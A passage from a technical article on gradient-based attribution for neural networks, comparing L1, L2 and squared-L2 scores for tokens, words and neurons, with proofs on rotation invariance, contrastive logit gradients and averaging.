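A phrase of $k$ tokens with equal norms outranks a single token of norm $t$ if each of its tokens has a norm above $t/k$ when we sum norms, or above $t/\sqrt k$ when we sum squares. For 16 tokens, the thresholds are $t/16$ and $t/4$. Summing L2 norms therefore favours long phrases much more than summing squared norms does, and the gap widens with length.

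L1 and squared L2 are both additive, but they can disagree about which unit matters more. Suppose that each of the three tokens has its whole gradient in one coordinate, so that its L1 and L2 norms are equal. Squared L2 gives the single token 9 and the phrase 8, while L1 gives the single token 3 and the phrase 4. Additivity guarantees only that each score gives consistent totals when we regroup the units, so it doesn't show which order is correct.

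One could also justify treating tokens as the smallest units and defining the score of a set of tokens as the sum of their L2 norms. This score is additive over sets of tokens, and it measures the largest first-order effect when every token can move the same Euclidean distance. But it depends on how the input is divided into tokens.

Sums tend to grow with length, so if one agent writes ten times as much as another, the mean or maximum may well be a fairer comparison. Yang and colleagues use the mean or maximum of an agent's token scores, and argue that the maximum reduces noise from irrelevant tokens. If the output consists of tokens A and B, the mean is 3.5 and the maximum is 4. Adding a third token with zero gradient lowers the mean to 2.33, but leaves the maximum at 4 and the sum at 7. The sum is the right choice for finding how much of the total comes from one agent's output.

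### Words made of several tokens

Language models usually split rare words into pieces, so "lackadaisical" may become several tokens, while "film" is one. People reading a heatmap generally want one score per word.

If A and B are the two pieces of a word, their scores add up to 7 under L1 and 13 under squared L2, the same scores the word's combined block gets. Under plain L2, the word gets 5 if we score the pieces separately and add the results, but 3.61 if we combine the pieces before scoring. *Unmasking Backdoors* avoids this problem as long as it ranks single tokens by their L2 norms. To score a trigger that spans several tokens, its user would have to add the tokens' squared L2 norms and then take the square root.

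Software doesn't always add the scores of the pieces. Inseq, a library for explaining the output of text-generating models, merges spans of tokens by default (as of 2024) with a rule called "absmax", which keeps the score with the largest absolute value and drops the others. Inseq's vector-norm function computes the L2 norm unless the user chooses a different order. With L2 scores, the word made of A and B would get 3, the same score as A alone.

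The choice can also change how words rank. With L1 scores, absmax gives the same word 4, so it ranks below a neighbouring one-piece word with a score of 5. Adding the pieces gives it 7 and puts it first. An advantage of absmax is that a word can't score higher merely because it is split into many pieces. But the word scores then no longer sum to the text's total, so absmax is a poor default for reporting percentages.

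Neither rule shows how the model would have treated the word if it had been a single token, because that would be a different input with a different gradient.

### Percentage shares

Dividing each token's score by the total gives its share. A has 43% of the combined score of A and B under L1 and 69% under squared L2, so the token with the majority depends on which of these two additive rules is used.

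An additive rule at least keeps a token's share fixed when we merge other tokens. Suppose a third token C has gradient $(2,0,0,0)$. Its share of the three-token total is 22% under L1, 24% under squared L2 and 29% under plain L2. If we merge A and B into one word, C's share stays the same under L1 and squared L2. Under plain L2, the new word's norm is 3.61, so C's share rises to 36%, although neither the model nor the text has changed.

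The ecological percentages can be added across variables because they come from sums of squared derivatives. In the Greek lake study, temperature's 50% and phosphorus's 17% add up to 67% for the pair. However, squaring exaggerates the contrast between them. Temperature's share is 2.9 times phosphorus's, but the square roots of the two sums differ only by a factor of 1.7.

Squaring generally gives the highest-scoring tokens a larger share of the total. If one token has an L2 norm of 3 and ten others have norms of 1, the top token gets 23% of the summed norms and 47% of the summed squares. The ranking is the same in both cases.

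This matters for some evaluations. In their 2025 paper, Arras and colleagues test whether scores point to the subject of a verb. One measure is whether the subject is among the two highest-scoring tokens, which depends only on the ranking. Another is the subject's share of all positive score. If the subject were the token with norm 3 in the example above, squaring would double its share without identifying the subject any better. Arras and colleagues tried both L1 and squared L2 but report only the better results, so readers can't see how much the choice of power affects them.

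Arras and colleagues (2016) compared plain and squared L2 directly. They built a vector for each newsgroup document by summing its word embeddings, weighted by the word scores. They scaled each vector to length one, so only the relative weights mattered, and plotted the documents in two dimensions. Plain L2 weights gave dense, partly overlapping clusters of topics, and squared L2 weights separated them better. Both were better than equal weights. This is modest evidence for squaring, because it rests on looking at plots for one dataset. Their other experiment, which deleted words in order of score, could not distinguish the two rules, because both rank the words in the same order.

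### Rotating the embedding axes

L1 and squared L2 differ in how they respond to a change of axes. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Storing each embedding $x$ as $\tilde x=Qx$, and undoing this with $Q^T$ before the rest of the network, gives the function $\tilde f(\tilde x)=f(Q^T\tilde x)$. By the chain rule, its gradient is

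$$\tilde g=Qg .$$

The gradient thus rotates with the embedding. Its squared L2 norm stays the same, because $\tilde g^T\tilde g=g^TQ^TQg=g^Tg$. But a rotation can change the L1 norm, and turning the first two axes by 45 degrees is enough to reverse the order of A and B under that norm.

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient before | $(3,0,0,0)$ | $(1,-1,1,-1)$ |
| Gradient after | $(2.12,2.12,0,0)$ | $(1.41,0,1,-1)$ |
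| L1 before | 3 | 4 |
| L1 after | 4.24 | 3.41 |
| Squared L2 before and after | 9 | 4 |

The L1 scores still add up in the new axes, but to about 7.66 instead of 7.

In a transformer, the architecture of today's language models, the rotation doesn't even need an extra layer. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies on this: one can apply an orthogonal transformation to the output of one component as long as the next component undoes it. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, give a short proof. They write a block of the network as $F(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step, and replace the weights by $W_{\text{in}}Q^T$ and $QW_{\text{out}}$. For a rotated input $Qx$, the new block gives

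$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^TQx)=QF(x).$$

The first matrix undoes the rotation before the nonlinear step, and the second restores it. The block then adds its result to the residual stream, which becomes $Qx+QF(x)=Q(x+F(x))$. The next block receives a rotated copy of its usual input, so the same argument applies to it.

Between blocks, many recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. This divisor depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change, so rotating the vector before or after the division gives the same result. RMSNorm's learned scales can be moved into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so it treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from other directions. A model with LayerNorm has to be rewritten with RMSNorm before the proof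 applies.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) applied such a rotation to a trained language model with a simplified RMSNorm, rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The test loss, about 3.02 before the rotation, changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The two versions of the model would have the same squared L2 scores apart from rounding, but generally different L1 scores.

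The L1 norm averaged over all rotations is an exact multiple of the L2 norm. In four dimensions the multiple is about 1.70, so A averages 5.09 and B averages 3.40. In thousands of dimensions, a single random rotation makes the entries of any gradient resemble draws from a normal distribution, so L1 scores become nearly proportional to L2 scores. If L1 and L2 rank tokens differently in the original model, the difference must therefore come from how the gradients line up with the stored axes.

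Rescaling a coordinate, however, can change squared L2 scores and their ranking. If we double the first coordinate of every embedding and have the network halve it before using it, the outputs stay the same, but the derivative with respect to that coordinate halves. A's gradient becomes $(1.5,0,0,0)$ and B's becomes $(0.5,-1,1,-1)$, with squared norms of 2.25 and 3.25, so B now ranks first. Squared L2 doesn't depend on the direction of the axes, but it does depend on their relative scales, just as it depends on whether an input is measured in metres or centimetres. Gradient × input stays the same under rotation and also under rescaling, where doubling a coordinate halves its derivative.

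RMSNorm gives some reason to accept the existing coordinate scales in a transformer. Stretching one coordinate changes the length RMSNorm divides by, so ordinary changes to the neighbouring weights generally can't compensate for a stretch, although they can compensate for a rotation.

### Whether the stored axes are arbitrary

The case against L1 is weaker if the stored axes have a special role in trained models, and there is evidence that they do. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature should spread over many coordinates. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis of activations in a 200-million-parameter model. Kurtosis equals 3 for a normal distribution and is higher when extreme values are common. It was far above 3 in the stored axes and almost exactly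 3 after a random rotation.

To find the cause, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with the simpler RMSNorm, but the effect remained. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that use it. These models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis in their residual stream was almost exactly 3, which made rounding errors an unlikely cause. The main remaining candidate was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They call this conclusion provisional.

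Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, explains how Adam depends on the choice of axes. Adam squares each entry of the loss gradient, and squaring a vector's entries before rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Reordering the axes or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. The L1 norm also changes under rotation but not under reordering or sign flips. Singh also notes that among norms built from $p$-th powers of single entries, only the one with $p=2$ is unchanged by rotation.

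In one of Singh's experiments, copies of a transformer began with the same function but differently rotated weights inside their attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Gradient descent kept the copies indistinguishable. Adam separated them at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention differed by 56%. This shows that Adam can make the choice of axes matter in a transformer. It supports the explanation of the outliers only indirectly, because Singh rotated weights inside the attention heads and not the residual stream.

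So a trained model's axes are probably not arbitrary. But Elhage and colleagues measured activations, and gradients may not concentrate in the same coordinates as large activations. Their rotated models also trained equally well, which suggests that the preferred axes are a side effect of training that the model doesn't need. A supporter of L1 can reasonably reply that a score should describe the model as it is, side effects included. But that isn't yet a reason to count movement along one stored axis differently from movement along a diagonal.

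### Squared L2 as the only rotation-free additive score

Squared L2 and its constant multiples are the only additive scores that rotation leaves unchanged, even though there are infinitely many additive scores, one for each function of a single derivative.

Let $S(g)$ be a non-negative score for gradients in two or more dimensions. Suppose that rotating $g$ leaves $S(g)$ unchanged, and that $S(u+v)=S(u)+S(v)$ whenever $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular. A rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, so $S$ depends only on length and we can write $S(g)=\varphi(\lVert g\rVert_2^2)$ for some function $\varphi$.

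Now choose any two non-negative numbers $s$ and $t$, and two perpendicular vectors with squared lengths $s$ and $t$. By Pythagoras' theorem, their sum has squared length $s+t$, so additivity gives

$$\varphi(s+t)=\varphi(s)+\varphi(t).$$

Applying this repeatedly gives $\varphi(q)=q\,\varphi(1)$ for every positive fraction $q$. Because $\varphi$ is never negative, the equation also shows that $\varphi$ can't decrease as its argument grows. For any positive real number $t$, $\varphi(t)$ therefore lies between the values at fractions just below and just above $t$, which leaves only $\varphi(t)=t\,\varphi(1)$. With $c=\varphi(1)$, the score is

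$$S(g)=c\,\lVert g\rVert_2^2 .$$

Every such score with $c>0$ gives A and B the ratio 9 to 4.

If rotation doesn't change a score, assuming additivity over perpendicular vectors is equivalent to assuming additivity over separate coordinates. We can rotate any two perpendicular vectors so that one lies along the first axis and the other along the second. Their nonzero coordinates are then separate, so their scores add up, and rotating back doesn't change the scores.

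The L1 norm is additive over separate coordinates but not over all perpendicular vectors. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular and have L1 norms of 2 each, but their sum, $(2,0)$, has an L1 norm of 2 instead of 4. Their squared L2 norms are 2 each and that of their sum is 4, so they do add up.

A function is orthogonally additive if its value at the sum of two perpendicular vectors equals the sum of its values at each vector. In *Orthogonally Additive and Orthogonally Increasing Functions on Vector Spaces*, Gudder and Strawther (1975) describe their question as a converse of Pythagoras' theorem. They prove that in two or more dimensions every non-negative orthogonally additive function is a multiple of the squared length. They don't need to assume that the function is unchanged by rotation, because additivity over all perpendicular pairs already rules out special axes.

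Non-negativity is essential, because every linear function is orthogonally additive too. Kochanek and Wyrobek-Kochanek (2012), in *Almost orthogonally additive functions*, quote the general form, which they credit to Ger, Szabó and Rätz:

$$S(g)=a(\lVert g\rVert_2^2)+b(g),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are themselves additive functions. Squared L2 is an example of the first term. Gradient × input is an example of the second, since for a fixed embedding it is a linear function of the gradient. Kochanek and Wyrobek-Kochanek also show that allowing a few exceptions makes little difference. If a function is additive for all perpendicular pairs outside a negligible set, it equals an orthogonally additive function almost everywhere.

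Because the squared L2 norm doesn't depend on the choice of axes, we can divide a squared score among perpendicular directions other than the stored coordinates. In *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014) define a classifier's sensitivity in a direction $v$ as the squared rate of change along $v$, averaged over inputs. This equals $v^TKv$, where $K$ is the average of $gg^T$. For any full set of perpendicular directions of length one, the sensitivities add up to the average squared gradient norm. For token B alone, the sensitivities are 1 along each of the four stored axes. Along B's own gradient and three directions perpendicular to it and to each other, they are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The absolute rates of change add up to 4 along the stored axes but 2 along the new directions.

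Koyamada and colleagues used this to find the combinations of pixels that a digit classifier was most sensitive to. The 784 pixels give 784 perpendicular directions, but the first ten or so accounted for most of the sensitivity in telling pairs of digits apart. Scores for single pixels can't reveal such combinations.

### Units of measurement

L1 has the advantage over squared L2 of keeping the same units as the derivative. If the output is a logit, an L1 score is in logits per unit of embedding movement, while a squared L2 score is in squared logits per squared unit. Doubling all the derivatives doubles every L1 score but quadruples every squared L2 score. Shares within one text stay the same either way, but squaring widens the differences between texts.

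The uniqueness proof shows that a non-negative score must be $c\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ if it is additive down to single coordinates and does not depend on the choice of axes. This score quadruples when the gradient doubles, so it cannot grow in proportion to the gradient unless it is zero everywhere. Gudder and Strawther also proved a result that does not require non-negativity. An orthogonally additive function must be linear if its absolute value never exceeds a fixed multiple of the vector's length. An additive score that grows in proportion to the gradient and has no preferred axes of its own is therefore a signed score of the same kind as gradient × input.

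There is no conflict in one dimension, because no two nonzero vectors are perpendicular and the only possible change of axis is a sign flip. The absolute derivative of a single activation has the right units and stays the same when the sign flips.

For tokens, the sum of L2 norms is a workable compromise. It gives A and B a combined score of 5, in the units of the derivative, and rotating the embedding axes doesn't change it. The uniqueness proof doesn't rule out this score, because the score is additive only between tokens and not between the coordinates of one token. That may be enough for ranking whole sentences under a fixed tokeniser. Additivity fails when the user merges pieces into words and scores each word as one block, since A and B together then score 3.61 instead of 5.

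## Where additivity fails for joint changes, combined outputs and averages

L1 and squared L2 scores add up across separate blocks of a single gradient, taken for one output at one input. Removing two tokens together can still have a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The scores for two outputs also generally don't add up to the score for their sum, and the average score over many inputs generally differs from the score of the average gradient.

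### Removing two units at once

The function $f=x_1x_2$ equals 1 at the point $(1,1)$, and both its derivatives there are 1. Each input therefore scores 1 under L1 and under squared L2, and the pair scores 2. Setting either input to zero lowers $f$ by 1, but setting both to zero still lowers it by only 1, because once one input is zero the other has no effect.

Two units interact when changing both has a different effect from the sum of the separate changes. Second derivatives show where this comes from. Let $H_{ij}$ be the rate at which the derivative with respect to $x_i$ changes as $x_j$ moves. For a change $\delta$,

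$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\sum_i g_i\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_i H_{ii}\delta_i^2+\sum_{i<j}H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j .$$

The first two sums treat each coordinate separately, and only the third depends on pairs. In the example, $H_{12}=1$ and the other second derivatives are zero, so the change is exactly $\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_1\delta_2$. Removing both inputs gives $-1-1+1=-1$. Lowering both by 0.01 gives $-0.02+0.0001$, so the interaction hardly matters for small changes.

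The gradient contains no information about $H_{ij}$, the matrix of mixed second derivatives for tokens $i$ and $j$. If each token has 4,096 embedding dimensions, this matrix has nearly 17 million entries. Effects add up for changes of every size only if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per token. Such a model couldn't represent how "not" changes the effect of "good" in "not good".

Units can also interact where all second derivatives are zero. A network built from $\max(0,\cdot)$ consists of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero within each piece. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, needed second derivatives to train their image classifiers, so they replaced this function with softplus, a smooth version. At $(1,1)$, the function $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$ has gradient $(1,1)$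 and all its second derivatives are zero. Yet setting one or both inputs to zero lowers it from 1 to 0, just as with the product.

Redundant units give the opposite error. The function $\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ equals 1 at $(1,1)$, and its gradient there is zero. Removing either input changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. A classifier may behave this way on a film review that contains both "superb" and "masterpiece" if either word is enough to make it confident. Both words would then have low gradient scores, and the sum of the scores would be too low to reflect how much the pair matters.

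### Moving two coordinates together

A squared score can mislead about joint changes even for a linear function, which has no interactions at all. Let $f=x_1-x_2$. The squared derivatives are 1 and 1, but raising both inputs by the same amount leaves $f$ unchanged. If the coordinates move in the proportions $v_1$ and $v_2$, the squared rate of change is

$$(v_1g_1+v_2g_2)^2=v_1^2g_1^2+v_2^2g_2^2+2v_1v_2\,g_1g_2 .$$

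The last term is the cross term. With $v=(1,1)$, it is −2 and cancels the other two terms. With $v=(1,-1)$, it is +2 and the total is 4. The cross term comes from squaring a first-order change, so it does not involve curvature.

Koyamada and colleagues average this expression over a dataset. The averages of $g_ig_j$ are the off-diagonal entries of their matrix $K$, while the usual squared scores are only the diagonal entries. An off-diagonal entry can be zero even if the two coordinates matter jointly at every input. For example, the gradient of $f=x_1x_2$ is $(1,1)$ at the point $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$ at the point $(1,-1)$, so $g_1g_2$ is 1 at the first point and −1 at the second, and its average over the two is 0.

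Keeping the signs of the derivatives can be informative. Koyamada and colleagues computed the direction to which their classifier was most sensitive on artificial digit images. This direction gave opposite signs to edges that should be present in a digit and edges that should be absent. A map of squared derivatives marks both kinds of edge as important without distinguishing them. Their third direction mattered more than their first for telling 9 from 4. It was strongest at the top edge, which is enough to separate the two digits.

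### The score of a sum of outputs

Suppose now that the input stays fixed but the quantity we differentiate is a sum, $f+h$. Gradients add, so the gradient of the sum is $\nabla f+\nabla h$. Its squared L2 norm is

$$\lVert\nabla f+\nabla h\rVert_2^2=\lVert\nabla f\rVert_2^2+\lVert\nabla h\rVert_2^2+2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla h ,$$

which again has a cross term. For L1 there is only an inequality. In each coordinate, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so $\lVert\nabla f+\nabla h\rVert_1\le\lVert\nabla f\rVert_1+\lVert\nabla h\rVert_1$. The gap can be large:

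| | $f$ | $h$ | Separate total | $f+h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $(2,0)$ | $(-2,1)$ | | $(0,1)$ |
| L1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Squared L2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

Increasing the first coordinate raises $f$ and lowers $h$ at the same rate, so it has no effect on their sum. The cross term is $2\cdot(-4)=-8$, which accounts for the difference between 9 and 1.

If the gradient of $h$ were $(2,1)$ instead, the combined gradient would be $(4,1)$. Its L1 norm is 5, which equals the sum of the separate L1 scores, but its squared L2 norm is 17, while the separate squared L2 scores sum to 9. In general, the L1 score of a combined output never exceeds the sum of the separate scores, while the squared L2 score can be smaller or larger than the sum. Squared L2 scores add if and only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and L1 scores add if and only if the two derivatives have opposite signs in no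 coordinate.

Gradient × input has neither problem because it is linear in the gradient. If both inputs equal 1, the scores are 2 for $f$, −1 for $h$ and 1 for their sum.

The log-probability of a language model's answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The L1 baseline in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* differentiates this sum, so a prompt word that makes one answer token more likely and another less likely can get a low score, even if its scores for the two tokens separately are high. *ABLE* uses gradient × input, so its score for an answer is the sum of the scores for the answer's tokens.

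### Why one token and not another

Sometimes the cancellation is the point. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask why a model predicted one token, the target $t$, and not another, the foil $r$. Their contrastive gradient norm for a token with embedding $x_i$ is

$$\lVert\nabla_{x_i}(S_t-S_r)\rVert_1 ,$$

where $S_t$ and $S_r$ are the model's outputs for the two candidates, for instance their logits. In the table above, let $f$ be the target's logit and $h$ be minus the foil's logit. The foil's own gradient is then $(2,-1)$. The first coordinate raises both logits equally and drops out, leaving a score of 1. Subtracting the two L1 scores would give $2-3=-1$, which isn't even a possible norm.

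Yin and Neubig's example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary scores such as gradient × input usually rank the last word of a prompt highest. Here that word is "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing" but doesn't distinguish "barking" from "crying" or "walking". In the contrastive versions of these scores, "dog" counts towards "barking" over "crying", and "stop" counts towards "barking" over "walking".

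To test this on more than a few examples, they used pairs of English sentences in which grammar determines the next word. In "Katherine can't help herself", the evidence for "herself" over "himself" is "Katherine". They ranked the tokens by score, took one divided by the rank of the first token that carried the evidence, and averaged the results, so that 1 is a perfect score. These are their results for GPT-2:

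| Sentence pattern | Random scores | L1 norm | Contrastive L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun and gender of its antecedent | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| "Even" with "often" instead of "ever" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Determiner directly before regular noun | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Determiner, adjective, regular noun | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Regular plural subject and verb | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Average of all 11 patterns | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

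The contrast helps a great deal with pronouns, but the average gain is small, and neither norm averages far above random scores. The plain norm sometimes does better, and the determiner rows suggest why. It may tend to give the last token a high score regardless of the question, which would favour a determiner directly before the noun. When an adjective comes between them, the plain norm's result falls from 0.60 to 0.24. Yin and Neubig found that, for most of the methods they tested, contrast helped more when the evidence was further from the prediction.

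The contrastive norm is unsigned, so "why barking and not crying" gets the same scores as "why crying and not barking". Yin and Neubig left both norms out of a study in which people used explanations to guess the model's output, partly for this reason and partly because the norms matched the grammatical evidence less well than the other methods did.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* later repeated most of the grammar test with several small language models. Its method, which follows each token's contribution to the logit difference through the layers, matched the evidence better than the contrastive norm did. The paper also dropped two of the subject–verb patterns. In "many people have", both "many" and "people" show that the verb should be plural, so a method that ranks "many" first isn't necessarily wrong.

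Researchers still use logit differences, though often with other scoring methods. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied errors by Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models on instruction-following, agent, mathematics and coding benchmarks. They subtracted the logit of a correct alternative from the logit of the wrong token. They then divided this difference among the input tokens using relevance propagation, which passes an output's value backwards through the layers. The results were informative for only some of the errors.

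A contrastive score has a clearer meaning than an ordinary one, but many errors have no obvious foil. Tan and colleagues required that substituting the foil token put the model back on a correct path, and that the two tokens' logits differ by more than 1. They found such a pair for 41% of the mathematics errors but for only 17% to 21% of the errors on the other benchmarks.

### Adding the same function to every logit

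There is a more basic reason to prefer a difference of logits. Choose any function $q(x)$ of the input and add it to every logit of a classifier. The new probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{e^{S_c+q}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+q}}=\frac{e^{q}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{q}\sum_k e^{S_k}}=p_c .$$

All probabilities, predictions and losses stay the same at every input. But the gradient of the logit changes from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c+\nabla q$, which can be any vector because $q$ is arbitrary.

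For example, let the target's gradient be $(2,0)$, the foil's $(2,-1)$ and $q$'s $(-2,5)$. Adding $q$ to both outputs changes the target's gradient to $(0,5)$ and the foil's to $(0,4)$. If each coordinate is a unit, the target's L1 scores change from 2 and 0 to 0 and 5, which reverses the ranking. The difference between the target's and foil's gradients is still $(0,1)$.

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a single logit's gradient is meaningless, and advise practitioners to avoid tools that rely on it. Adding the same function $q$ to every logit adds $q\sum_k c_k$ to a weighted sum of logits, $\sum_k c_kS_k$, so $q$ has no effect when the weights sum to zero. This is true of a difference of two logits, whose weights are 1 and −1. The gradient of a log-probability is also unaffected, because it is a weighted sum of logit gradients whose weights sum to zero.

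In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built such a model from VGG19, an image classifier. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM heatmaps for the logits then highlighted the top-left corner of the image, whether the picture showed a football, a maze or a dog. The change did not affect the heatmaps for the probabilities.

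People may not train networks with such an addition, but training wouldn't remove one, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $q$ is zero. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* suggests that two training runs could end with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients, but gives no example. Penalties on large weights probably also discourage extreme cases, so the argument proves that logit gradients can mislead, but not how often they do.

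The ambiguity arises in ordinary use of language models, which compute each token's logit as the dot product of the final hidden state with that token's output vector. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, gives a short proof that adding the same vector to all the output vectors leaves the probabilities unchanged. This addition shifts every logit by the dot product of the added vector with the hidden state, so the shift depends on the input.

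TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of language models, used to centre a model's weights by default when loading it. Version 3 keeps the original weights and logits, and the migration guide lists centring the output vectors as a separate option. Centring subtracts the average output vector from each one, so a logit's gradient norm can depend on how someone loaded the model, even though the probabilities don't.

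Centring removes the ambiguity, since a centred logit is a contrast with the average of all the logits, but it doesn't necessarily make the score useful. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated an experiment that changed images slightly in the direction of the signs of four gradients, using nine image classifiers. The plain logit gradient and the contrast with the mean of the other classes raised the target's logit. Contrasts with the strongest other class, or with all other classes weighted by probability, raised the target's probability and the classifiers' accuracy. With a thousand classes, the average competing class is mostly irrelevant to the decision.

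The probability-weighted contrast turns out to be the gradient of the log-odds of the target against everything else:

$$\nabla\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}=\nabla S_t-\sum_{k\ne t}\frac{p_k}{1-p_t}\,\nabla S_k .$$

Multiplying the weighted gradient by $1-p_t$ gives the gradient of the log-probability, so both gradients give the same token ranking for any one input. Eriksson and colleagues also tested the weighting with Grad-CAM on bird photographs. When they blurred everything except the regions with positive scores for the second most likely species, that species' probability relative to the top one rose from 0.29 to 0.46 with logit heatmaps and to 0.76 with weighted ones.

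*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that gradient-based methods located the relevant regions better when they explained logits, although their overall results varied considerably between logits and probabilities. So the gradients of ordinary trained models seem to carry useful information that the shift argument alone doesn't predict.

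Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that gradients look sensible because a classifier's logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and that they look more sensible when this hidden model is accurate. They trained one image classifier to make the hidden model more accurate and another to make it less accurate. They then used each classifier's gradients to choose the least important pixels for an ordinary classifier, replaced those pixels with the average colour, and measured the ordinary classifier's accuracy. Accuracy stayed higher with the improved classifier's gradients than with the ordinary classifier's own. This is good evidence for their explanation, but it weakens the case for treating a sensible-looking map as proof that it describes the model under study.

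### Averaging gradients and averaging scores

Contrasts don't protect against every change that is invisible in the output. Srinivas and Fleuret also consider adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=1000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1.

SmoothGrad, a common remedy for noisy gradients, suppresses such ripples. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines it as the mean gradient over copies of the input with normally distributed noise added. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 moves the input across several periods of the ripple, so positive and negative slopes cancel. On an otherwise flat loss, the mean slope is nearly zero, although the cancellation is incomplete in practice and 50 copies typically leave a mean slope of about 0.1. Taking the absolute value for each copy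 before averaging gives about 0.64 instead, and averaging the squares gives 0.5.

Averaging before taking the norm never gives a larger L1 or L2 score than averaging afterwards. For squares the difference has a simple form. If $\bar g_i$ is the mean of a derivative over the examples or copies, then

$$\text{mean of } g_i^2=\bar g_i^{\,2}+\text{variance of } g_i .$$

For a block, the mean squared L2 score equals the squared L2 norm of the mean gradient plus the total variance of the derivatives. The score is additive across separate units whether the gradients are averaged before or after taking the squared norm. Averaging first gives a high score when a unit pushes the output in a consistent direction, while averaging afterward gives a high score whenever the output is sensitive to the unit.

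If a unit has derivatives of 2 and −2 in two examples, the mean gradient gives a score of 0, while the mean absolute derivative is 2 and the mean square is 4. Reporting only the 0 would suggest that the unit has no effect on the output. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore describe the practice of checking the mean and standard deviation together. If both are near zero, the variable has no relationship with the output. A nonzero mean with almost no spread indicates a linear relationship, and a large spread indicates a nonlinear one. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026), which divides the difference between two class logits among learned concepts, similarly defines mean signed and mean absolute scores.

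The choice of norm over examples also determines how much weight rare cases get. Suppose one variable has a derivative of 1 in all of 100 observations, while another has a derivative of 10 in a single observation and 0 in the rest. Their mean absolute derivatives are 1 and 0.1, their root mean squares are both 1, and their maxima are 1 and 10. Pizarroso and colleagues plot the full range of such averages, from the mean to the maximum, so that a variable with a strong but local effect isn't overlooked.

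Averages over texts also depend on which output is differentiated. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a paper on tracing predictions back to training examples, notes that the gradient of the usual loss shrinks with $1-p_t$ as the model becomes confident, while the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the logits does not. If two texts have the same log-odds gradient but target probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, differentiating the log-probability gives the less certain text 50 times the weight of the other in an L1 average and 2,500 times in a squared L2 average.

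Averaging raw gradients also requires each coordinate to represent the same thing in every example. Noisy copies of one text meet this requirement because the third token is always the same word, and so does a variable such as water temperature. Unrelated texts don't, because their third tokens are unrelated. Koyamada and colleagues had the same problem with handwritten digits, where a pixel on a stroke in one image may be beside the stroke in the next.

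## Gradient norms as scores for neurons

Neurons are easier than tokens to score over a whole dataset because a neuron, unlike a token position, keeps the same incoming and outgoing weights in every text. A neuron's score is computed from the derivative of the output with respect to its activation. In the toy network from the first section, the derivatives for the two hidden neurons are 2 and −1, so their L1 scores are 2 and 1, and their squared L2 scores are 4 and 1.

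In a language model, a neuron's block contains one derivative per token position. Suppose one neuron has derivatives 3, −3, 0 and 0 at four positions, while another has a derivative of 1 at all four. Summing the absolute values gives 6 and 4, summing the squares gives 18 and 4, and summing the raw derivatives gives 0 and 4. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) multiplies each derivative by the activation and takes the maximum over positions, which suits a neuron that matters at a single word. It then adds up the scores over a set of questions, with more weight on those where the model gives the correct answer a high probability.

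A neuron can have a large derivative even when it is inactive. In the toy network, the derivative for $h_1$ is 2 at every input, including those where $h_1$ is zero, because it is the weight from $h_1$ to the output. So in the last hidden layer, the gradient score can't show which neurons were active for a given input. Activation × gradient, the neuron version of gradient × input, is zero for an inactive neuron.

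### Gradients of activations and gradients of weights

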